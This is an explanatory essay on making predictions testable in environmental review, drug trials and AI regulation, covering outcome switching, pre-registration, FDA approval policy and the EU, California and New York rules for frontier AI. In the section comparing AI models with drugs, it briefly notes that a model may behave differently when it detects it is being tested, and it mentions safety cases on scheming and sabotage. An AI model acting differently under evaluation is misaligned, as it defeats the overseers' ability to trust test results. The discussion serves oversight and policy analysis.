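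Under a 1978 US regulation, an agency that lacked important information about a project's harm first had to obtain it, unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. If the agency couldn't get the information and still wanted to proceed, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

Fogleman, in *Worst Case Analyses*, describes a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. In the worst case, a tanker would lose its entire cargo in the bay, but the Army Corps of Engineers could model the spread of the oil for only the first 24 hours. A federal appeals court ordered the Corps to analyse the worst case anyway. The court thought that the 24-hour model and data on tides and currents would support a useful analysis without unreasonable speculation.

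The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the regulation, withdrew the worst-case analysis requirement in April 1986. It still wanted agencies to disclose missing information and to evaluate potential harm even when information was missing, but it considered worst-case analysis an "unproductive and ineffective" way to do that because it could lead to endless speculation (Federal Register, 1986). Under the replacement, agencies had to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts with generally accepted methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture".

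Most comments on the proposal favoured a change. Businesses and industry sent 81 of the 184 comments, and public interest groups sent 30. Fogleman reports that business generally supported the council while environmental organisations opposed it, and that some senators thought the change would weaken the law's benefits to the public.

Fogleman's own objection is that the agency that wants to go ahead also decides which evidence is "credible". If it finds none, it can comply by disclosing the gap and explaining its relevance, without describing what might go wrong. The old rule required the agency to describe the harm first.

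Both sides had a point. A worst case is a poor test of an agency's knowledge, because the agency can always describe a disaster larger than any that will happen. A decade without a disaster also doesn't refute a small probability of one. But the old rule at least ensured that the officials approving an oil port had read about a full tanker spilling all its oil into the bay. The rule was useful mainly because it informed the decision, which didn't require anyone to check a prediction later. A reviewer of an AI safety case could ask for a worst case for the same reason, even if nobody can give it a reliable probability.

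Fogleman expected the withdrawal to cause confusion because courts in at least two regions had already ruled that NEPA itself required worst-case analyses. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1989, in a case about a ski resort.

The 1986 replacement no longer binds agencies either, because the council removed all of its NEPA regulations in 2025 and left agencies to rely on their own procedures. In a case about a Utah railway that year, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much a statement needs to cover. Agencies may now differ more in how they treat missing information, and courts are less likely to correct them. Auditors will need years of data from projects approved under the new arrangements to learn whether predictions have become vaguer.

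### Making someone look

Under Canada's environmental assessment law of 1992, which later laws have replaced, the design of a follow-up programme had to consider both the accuracy of the predictions and the effectiveness of the measures against harm (*Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*). Someone who expects to run such a programme has a practical reason to want clear predictions, because it's hard to plan measurements that would test a prediction of "minor effects on fish".

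Follow-up can still come too late to influence the developer. Authorities have more power before construction. Glasson gives the example of Hornsea 2, an offshore wind farm in the North Sea, where the developer couldn't start work until local authorities had approved its plan for jobs and skills. He recommends clear "trigger points" like this, along with regular public reports and independent checks. He lists the lack of trigger points at Hinkley among the reasons outcomes there differed from predictions.

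The condition at Hornsea required only a plan, and the plan could be vague. A stricter condition would let the second phase of a project begin only if the first had met a measured target.

### Strategy or ignorance?

The auditors mostly examined finished documents and outcomes, so they couldn't tell why someone chose a vague phrase. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says poor predictions may result from practitioners' lack of skill, their conscious or unconscious biases, inadequate data, or natural and social systems that are too complex to predict accurately. It also says practitioners tend to leave uncertainty out of their reports, perhaps because they are unaware of it or because they want to appear confident and "avoid challenge".

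That last motive is different from a fear of later refutation. A vague phrase gives opponents nothing specific to attack during the review, which can help a developer even if nobody ever audits the prediction. This may be why vague predictions survive in places with almost no follow-up. Developers there have little reason to fear a later audit, but they still have to get through the public hearing.

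Comparing predictions within the same statement would help show whether vagueness comes from weak science or from strategy. If weak science is the cause, authors should be equally vague about harms and benefits that are equally hard to predict. If they give exact numbers for jobs but only adjectives for wildlife, strategy becomes more likely, though wildlife may be harder to forecast. A fairer comparison would use two forecasts from the same model. For example, a developer might use one traffic model to predict both shorter journeys, which it wants to advertise, and extra noise, which it doesn't.

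The direction of errors is also evidence. If a developer makes 20 independent forecasts, each as likely to miss in the developer's favour as against it, the chance that 15 or more will miss in its favour is about 2%. Such a result would count against simple ignorance, but it wouldn't prove deceit, because sincere optimists also make errors in one direction. To distinguish optimism from deceit, an investigator would want to see what the developer told its lenders. Optimism wouldn't explain, for example, why a mining company promised the government 1,000 jobs while its bank's financial model assumed 600.

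Researchers could also study how the chance of an audit affects what developers write. A government could choose half of all new statements by lottery for an audit and tell each developer beforehand whether its statement was chosen. If the developers who expect an audit collect more data and write more clearly than the others, the old vagueness came at least partly from a lack of incentive. If they write more vaguely, they were probably protecting themselves. If there is no difference, the science may be too weak to support clearer predictions.

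Until someone collects such evidence, the audits are consistent with a mixture of causes. The clearest evidence that strategy isn't the whole explanation is that many developers made claims an auditor could refute, including the coal companies whose claims proved badly wrong. The coal mines also show why the absence of a penalty matters, since a developer has little need for vague wording if it can win approval with a false number and faces no penalty later.

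### A wrong number or an untestable phrase

Peter Duinker, a Canadian environmental scientist, argued in the 1980s that a quantitative forecast that turns out to be wrong is better than a qualitative one that can't be tested, because people can learn from the error. If a developer predicts that a dam will cut the number of trout by 10% and the number falls by 40%, biologists know that their model failed and roughly by how much, and the next authority to review a similar forecast can treat it with suspicion. If the developer predicts only "some reduction in trout", the prediction will be correct whether the number falls by 10% or 40%, and biologists won't learn that their model was wrong.

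A number alone isn't enough for this. Duinker and Baskerville (1986), in *A systematic approach to forecasting in environmental impact assessment*, want analysts and decision-makers to choose together what to forecast, how to measure it, and over what area and period. They should also work out how sensitive the results are to particular uncertainties. For the trout, they might agree on the average autumn count over five years in the three kilometres below the dam. Agreeing on this beforehand prevents the developer from picking the best year or the healthiest stretch of river, much as registering trials in advance is supposed to stop drug researchers from picking their best result.

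The main objection is that numbers can give a false impression of knowledge. Pilkey and Pilkey-Jarvis (2007) argue in *Useless arithmetic* that many mathematical models used in environmental policy rest on unrealistic assumptions and lend support to unwise decisions. In *Prediction in science and policy*, Sarewitz and Pielke raise the more general doubt that the expectations placed on predictions made to guide policy rest partly on confusion. Scientists traditionally used predictions to test hypotheses about stable natural laws, whereas governments now want predictions of complex events to help them make decisions. A forecast that tests a theory well may be a poor basis for a decision such as whether to approve a dam.

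Duinker's argument is about what people learn after the outcome, and the objection is about what officials do before it, so both can be right about the same number. The forecast of coal jobs in British Columbia misled officials when they approved the mines, but it was specific enough for Collard and colleagues to later measure how misleading it had been. A false number is most dangerous when officials rely on it and nobody checks it afterward. In that case, an adjective might be safer because it at least looks uncertain.

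Officials can increase the benefit and reduce the harm by asking for a range with a stated probability and discounting it based on how similar forecasts turned out. If mines have typically created about 60% of the jobs their developers promised, an official can read a promise of 1,000 jobs as about 600. Three mines are far too few to set that discount, and developers would start to inflate their promises once they knew about it, unless they were also penalized for doing so.

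Repeated small projects are a quicker way to build such a record. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) suggests that monitoring could improve predictions for small marinas and routine dredging, and describes a forecast for a new marina based on comparing marine life at existing marinas and natural sites. Because there are many small marinas, biologists can find out within a few years whether a prediction method works, before anyone relies on it for a large port.

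## What comparisons of drug trials with their plans found

A drug company has to test its main claim before approval, whereas the coal companies in British Columbia won approval with forecasts that nobody checked until years later. Early US drug laws required little more than accurate labels (from 1906) and safety (from 1938), as Narayan, Irvin and colleagues recount in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026). Since Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, companies have also had to show in "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they have done so.

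### From a claim to a verdict

The claim "this drug is good for the heart" would be as hard to refute as "the model poses low risk". Researchers therefore write a protocol before a trial starts, setting out who will take part, what treatment the control group will get and how they will analyse the data. They also specify the primary outcome, the measurement that determines whether the trial succeeds. Statisticians use "pre-specification" to mean fixing in writing, before the data exist, what to measure and what result will count as success. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks for enough detail that someone else could reproduce the results. The usual threshold for success gives a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

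Researchers also enter the trial and its planned outcomes in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which Congress created through a 1997 law. The company must give the FDA information on all trials it sponsored before approval, including failed trials, and the agency's medical and statistical reviewers examine them. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used these reviews as its data.

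AIM-HIGH, an American trial of niacin, shows how a claim can fail under this system. Doctors had prescribed niacin for decades because it improves cholesterol levels. The trial tested whether adding slow-release niacin to a statin, the standard cholesterol drug, would prevent deaths and cardiovascular events such as heart attacks. The researchers chose a combined count of these as the primary outcome and designed the trial to detect a 25% reduction.

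About 16% of the patients in each group had such an event. The rate with niacin was 1.02 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.2), according to *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*. A 25% reduction would have given a ratio of 0.75, well below that interval.

Supporters of niacin had explanations. *Niacin Alternatives for Dyslipidemia* points out that the control group had also received some niacin, and that almost 20% of all patients had taken it before the trial. These may be good reasons to run a better trial, but because the researchers had named the outcome in advance, nobody could call this one a success based on the improved cholesterol. In 2016, the FDA withdrew its approval for taking slow-release niacin with a statin, citing AIM-HIGH among other trials.

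### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration matters. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The trial investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

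Pre-specification could produce such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their best result afterwards. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 13 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 28%, though real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Among the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant positive result on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of these trials could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

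That is suggestive, but as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, a before-and-after comparison can't establish that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after.

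The kind of outcome changed as well. Going by the primary outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about 16 of the 30 early trials used a measurement such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measurements are often easier to improve than survival. But among the remaining trials, which mostly counted deaths, strokes and heart attacks, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes can't explain the whole drop.

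Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its registry entry came before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000. Some researchers may therefore have registered their outcomes long after their trials began. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years, with the date of each entry, would give much stronger evidence.

### Outcomes switched in leading journals

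A public plan is only useful if someone compares it with the trial's published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. At least two people checked each trial's reported outcomes against its protocol or register entry. When the team found a discrepancy, it sent the journal a correction letter.

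| What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported | 451 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without disclosure | 365 |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The 87% figure makes the reporting look worse than it was, because omitting one minor outcome out of a dozen was enough to prompt a letter. A more serious failure, omitting a planned primary outcome altogether, occurred in 13 of the 67 trials. Goldacre and colleagues counted changes to outcomes as correct reporting if researchers disclosed them. They added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and disclosed the additions.

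They didn't test whether the switches made treatments look better. An earlier review they cite included eight studies that did, and switching had favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials broke, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted. The *New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. It also had the best record on primary outcomes, with 96% reported correctly, so rejecting letters doesn't necessarily mean that a journal has the most errors.

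### Antidepressants at the FDA and in print

The FDA has both the plan and the data, but a journal's readers usually see only the article. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much this matters by searching the published literature for each of the 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA for 12 approved antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their results.

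| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA judged 51% to be positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

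A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, extended the set to 105 depression trials. Ten negative trials appeared positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary and secondary ones. People outside the companies could have known this only from the FDA's reviews. Subtracting the original 74 trials suggests that about 11 of 16 newer negative trials were published, compared with 14 of 36 older ones. Publication may have improved, though some of the older trials could have been published between the two studies.

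If antidepressants were useless, only about 2 of the 74 trials should have come out positive by luck, not 38. A modestly effective drug will often fail in a small trial.

Drug trials show why a regulator has to know about every test. The FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 0.06% chance of passing two trials out of two, but about a 0.6% chance if the company runs five and needs only two successes. A regulator can allow for this only if it knows about the failed trials. In its 2026 draft, the FDA says that it will consider all relevant trials and that a clear failure could call the successes into question. If an AI developer tried 20 kinds of attack and reported 17, a regulator would likewise need to know about the other three.

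### Weak rivals and stand-in measurements

A company that can't change its claim after the trial can still choose an easy one beforehand, such as that its drug works better than a poor alternative. Suppose an old treatment cures 40% of patients, the current standard cures 60% and a new drug cures 50%. The company can truthfully say that its drug beats an established treatment. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), who were both senior FDA officials, acknowledge that critics have faulted the agency for allowing comparisons with drugs Americans no longer use.

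In a non-inferiority trial, the company only has to show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. If the margin is 10 percentage points, a drug that cures 52% of patients might pass against one that cures 60%, and a later drug that cures 44% might then pass against the one that cures 52%. The FDA's draft adds that when two drugs perform equally well, either both worked in the trial or neither did, and it's impossible to tell which without a placebo group.

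Companies can also measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcome patients care about. This can save years, because cholesterol changes within weeks and a heart attack may take a decade to occur. But a drug that improves the surrogate may not improve patients' health. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol levels, but *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* reports that patients who took it with a statin had a 25% higher rate of cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death than patients who took the statin alone.

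Approvals based on other surrogates have helped patients. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that the fall in deaths was later visible in national statistics. "The drug will lower cholesterol by 20%" and "the drug will restore normal blood counts" are equally falsifiable. They differ in the evidence connecting the measurement to survival, and pre-specification does not provide that evidence. Capability thresholds in AI safety cases also depend on a connection between what is measured and the outcome that matters.

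### Confirmatory trials that come late

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval procedure has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then test for the benefit itself in a confirmatory trial, but it has little reason to hurry once the drug is on sale. If the drug earns $500 million a year and the company expects the trial to fail, each year of delay is worth about $500 million.

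In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Scheffer Cliff reported in *JAMA* on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%). The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, including at least 9 without such proof. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 still had no final decision after a median of 6.3 years. The drugs without a proven benefit may still help patients, because a trial can be too small or end too early to detect longer survival.

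The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug and allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Starting the trial before approval prevents the worst delays, since patients who can already buy the drug may be reluctant to join a trial and risk getting the placebo, but a company can still run the trial slowly.

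Weak enforcement has undermined similar deadlines. US rules allow fines of up to $10,000 a day if a company doesn't publish a trial's results within a year. Narayan and colleagues report that by 2021, four years after the penalties took effect, the FDA had sent only four notices of noncompliance and collected none of the estimated $19 billion in potential fines. For the drugs they studied, the average delay before publication was longer than a year throughout.

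### When a useless drug isn't worth testing

The cost of a trial can itself keep useless drugs away. The economist Aleksey Tetenov analysed this in 2016 by treating approval as a bet, in which a company pays for a trial and wins the right to sell its drug if the trial succeeds. Let $C$ be the cost of the trial, $R$ the value of approval and $\alpha$ the chance that a useless drug passes. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to gain

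$$\alpha R - C,$$

so it will stay away if $\alpha < C/R$.

Stephen Bates and colleagues built on this idea in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), where they give an example with a trial that costs $10 million.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Value of approval | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | −$5 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | +$40 million |
| 0.5% | $1 billion | −$5 million |

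If the prize is $1 billion and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, testing even useless drugs is profitable on average. If companies tested 1,000 of them, the regulator would approve about 50. A pass mark that works well for a minor drug can therefore fail for a potential bestseller. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends setting $\alpha$ at roughly a quarter of $C/R$, which is 0.25% for this trial with a $1 billion prize.

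Bob could profit from Alice's urn contract because he chose his own claim, and could choose it at random. A drug company can't do that, because the regulator has already decided what kind of claim it wants (this drug beats that comparator), and a useless drug has the same small chance of passing whatever the company says about it. The company also has to pay for a failed trial, which works like a penalty except that nobody has to collect it.

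But $\alpha$ has to be a useless drug's true chance of passing, which is why pre-specification matters so much. If a trial costs $30 million and has a fixed primary outcome with a 2.5% chance of a false pass, a useless drug is worth testing only if approval would bring in more than $1.2 billion. If the company can pick the best of 13 independent outcomes afterwards, the chance of a false pass rises to 28%, and the threshold falls to about $107 million. Being able to switch outcomes therefore also gives the company more reason to test useless drugs.

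Stricter tests can also discourage companies from running trials of drugs that work. Suppose a working drug has an 80% chance of passing this $30 million trial. The company will run the trial if approval is worth more than $37.5 million. If the regulator cuts the chance that an ineffective drug passes from 2.5% to 0.06% and the trial stays the same size, the working drug will pass only about a third of the time, and approval must be worth about $90 million. Drugs for small groups of patients may then never reach a trial. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models a regulator that sets the threshold by weighing the risk of approving ineffective drugs against the risk of rejecting working ones, knowing that the threshold will affect which companies apply.

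The model assumes that companies know roughly how good their drugs are and care about their average profit. A start-up whose only asset is one drug may gamble on a trial that loses money on average, especially if it is spending investors' money. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) therefore accounts for a company's attitude to risk. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the model to companies that adjust an experiment as data come in.

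### One trial instead of two

In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced that the agency would by default require one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, or trials of related drugs. The FDA had been allowed to approve drugs this way since 1997, and often did. Narayan and colleagues found that 69.4% of the new drugs approved in 2024 relied on a single trial, and that the average number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. An expert quoted by BioPharm International (2026) noted that cancer and rare-disease drugs were already being approved on the basis of one trial. The change therefore matters most for common diseases.

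Prasad and Makary calculate that 250 in 10,000 inert drugs would pass one trial by luck, but only 6 in 10,000 would pass two. In Tetenov's model, if each trial costs $30 million and only one is required, a useless drug is worth testing when approval is worth more than $1.2 billion, as it is for many successful drugs. If two trials are required, and the company pays for the second only after the first succeeds, approval must be worth about $49 billion.

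Prasad and Makary answer that companies rarely test inert substances now, because they understand much better how drugs act on the body. They add that two trials with a bad comparator or an analysis plan written afterwards can mislead as badly as one trial. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on the disease. Nobody fully understands the biology of depression, for example, so the old reason for a second trial still applies there. Prasad and Makary accept this in part, saying that the FDA may still ask for two trials when it is unclear how a drug works or when the outcome is a surrogate.

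Makary also told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. This is correct if the single trial is larger and has a stricter threshold for passing. Suppose each of two trials would detect a working drug 80% of the time. A single trial about 1.6 times as large as each of them, with a 0.06% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work, would have the same error rates as the pair and need fewer patients overall. However, it couldn't reveal a flaw in its own design, while a second trial with a different design might.

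The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance is more cautious than the February article. It says the agency may expect a stricter pass mark when the earlier evidence for a drug is weak, but gives no number, and it never calls one trial the default. The draft is still open for comment. The agency's leadership has also changed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the later acting commissioner, Diamantas, had backtracked on policies Makary issued in journal articles. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the acting commissioner had been replaced again. It is therefore uncertain how firmly the agency will hold to a one-trial default.

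The FDA has loosened its rules further for rare diseases. In September 2025, it announced that for some very rare genetic diseases it would accept one trial, possibly without a control group, plus strong supporting evidence. A February 2026 draft allows companies developing treatments tailored to individual patients to rely partly on a "plausible mechanism" (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026)). A plausible mechanism is a reason to expect that a drug will work, and it is harder to refute than a trial result. But even where the June draft permits a looser pass mark, the company still has to set it in advance and agree it with the FDA, so it can't decide after the trial what counts as success.

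### How AI models differ from drugs

Drug regulators can demand precise claims partly because drugs are easy to test repeatedly. Whether one patient has a heart attack has little bearing on whether the next one does, so 3,000 patients provide close to 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. Attacks on an AI model are less independent, because one attacker who finds a gap in its safeguards can tell everyone else. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

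A drug sold years after its trial contains the same molecule that was tested, but an AI developer may replace a model within months and change its tools and instructions even sooner. If every version needed a three-year trial, the developer would replace each version before its trial ended.

The outcomes in drug trials are also frequent. About one patient in six had a cardiovascular event during AIM-HIGH, which gave the researchers more than 500 events to compare. AI catastrophes are too rare to use as a trial's outcome.

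Drug trials have the same difficulty with rare harms. They mostly test whether a drug works, and the FDA warns that a trial large enough to show that may be too small to show the drug is safe. Even if none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, a drug taken by 10 million people could still cause thousands of cases, which doctors would discover only after approval. For rare harms, drug regulation is therefore a weaker model for AI than its record on effectiveness suggests.

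Registering a test plan in advance is more useful for the parts of a safety case that concern frequent events, such as how often a filter lets attack code through. A developer could register its list of attacks and its pass mark before testing, run every listed attack against the version it plans to release, and give the regulator all the results.

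## What AI rules require developers to commit to

A drug company has to name its test and its pass mark in advance because the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. The European Union, California and New York have all written rules for the most capable AI models, but none makes a developer wait for official approval before release. The rules require the developer to submit or publish documents, and they punish some failures afterwards. The more specific those documents have to be, the more a regulator can hold the developer to.

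### Measurable tiers in Europe

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed of the three. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who follow it explain in a safety framework how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They then justify that decision for a particular model in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

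Measure 4.1 requires the framework to divide each major risk into tiers that are "measurable" and refer to what the model can do. For instance, a tier for cyberattacks could begin when a model completes 4 of 10 set network attacks. Anyone who runs the same 10 attacks can check whether the developer put its model in the right tier.

The developer also has to add a safety margin for possible errors in its tests, taking into account how accurate similar tests were in the past. Suppose its last model completed 2 attacks in the developer's own tests, but outside hackers later got it to complete 3. If the next model completes 3 in the developer's tests, its real score may be 4 or 5, so the developer should put it in the higher tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

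Measure 3.4 is much looser. The developer must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but can do so in words. One of the Code's own examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A Model Report can therefore include a test score that anyone could check and still estimate harm in terms that no event would clearly contradict. This leniency is reasonable because a developer forced to give a number for a rare catastrophe would often have to invent one.

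Measure 7.2 comes closest to requiring a falsifiable claim. The developer must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". DeepMind's safety case on scheming did not state any. One developer could write that its justification lapses if the model's capabilities change significantly, and another that it lapses if outside testers get the model to complete a fourth attack. Both answers arguably meet the requirement, but the AI Office could check only the second.

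Under Measure 7.3, the developer must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, which makes it harder to report only the favourable ones. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If the developer scored 10% of the samples wrongly, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including a mistake, and 30 would have a 96% chance.

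In its framework, the company must also forecast when it expects to have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts are unusually testable, because many will prove right or wrong within a few years. The AI Office could track their accuracy, and trust a company's other judgements less if its models keep reaching new tiers earlier than it predicted.

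CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release, although they choose the acceptable level themselves. This protection is limited because a developer can update its framework as it sees fit, provided that it records how and why. A company that dislikes a test result could therefore still change the tier, but the AI Office would be able to see the change in the record.

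### Who enforces the Code

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission enforces the Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).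 By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). How definite an answer to Measure 7.2 has to be will depend on which answers the AI Office sends back, because an inquiry into an incident doesn't settle that.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the office's enforcement relies on definitions that developers largely wrote. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to choose. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly objects that developers have so much discretion over methods, baselines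 and reporting formats that the AI Office can't easily compare different companies' evaluations of biological risks.

Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders have to judge mainly by what companies choose to publish. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July how its safety work fits the Code. OpenAI's framework from May already contained a promise like Measure 7.2, but outsiders can check the conditions OpenAI records only if it publishes them. Anthropic came closer to publishing such conditions in one of its sabotage reports, where it listed claims that must remain true for the assessment to cover later models.

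### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and its use of outside assessors.

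The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. DeepMind's safety case had no such numerical definition. But the law sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be, and it doesn't require a company's own thresholds to be measurable. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law basically asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

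A company can also change the plan. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

SB 53 separately forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large companies also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception while amending the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

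Companies also no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models that only their own staff use, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. They send the state confidential summaries instead, a change that received less attention. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about safeguards for this kind of internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law, with the same ban on false or misleading statements and exception for good faith. But the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

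The Act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That office could define "in detail", for example by requiring developers to specify a test and a score for every threshold. California's law has no comparable provision for making frameworks more precise without new legislation.

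| | EU Code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| How definite thresholds must be | Measurable | No stated standard | Described "in detail" |
| Must the developer say what would undo its justification? | Yes, under the Code | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
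| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### How a precise promise can cost more

Suppose one company writes in its Californian framework that it will pause a training run within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and does so 99 times out of 100. Another writes that it responds "promptly", and takes four hours every time. The first company is much safer, but it could owe a penalty for the one time it broke its framework, while the second has arguably never broken its own.

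The good-faith exception doesn't help the first company, because it covers only statements. SB 53 lists failure to comply with a framework as a separate violation, with no such exception. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer "appropriate measures" to "within 30 minutes". A company can also remove a number from its framework after finding that it can't meet that number.

The exception reduces the problem for statements. If a developer honestly and reasonably claims that at most 1 in 1,000 attacks will succeed, and the true rate turns out to be 1 in 300, it shouldn't owe anything. But it may have to prove in court that the claim was reasonable, by handing over test records and emails, while a developer that claimed only "strong safeguards" may never have to.

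A $1 million fine is a weak reason to be vague, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. Investigations, lawsuits by customers or shareholders, and embarrassing headlines could cost far more, and publishing a number that turns out to be wrong makes all of them more likely. In the EU, the same company could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, or about $600 million, but a vague threshold can itself be a failure to follow the Code. European rules therefore give lawyers a reason to ask for precise thresholds, though not for precise estimates of harm.

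### Puffery and half-truths

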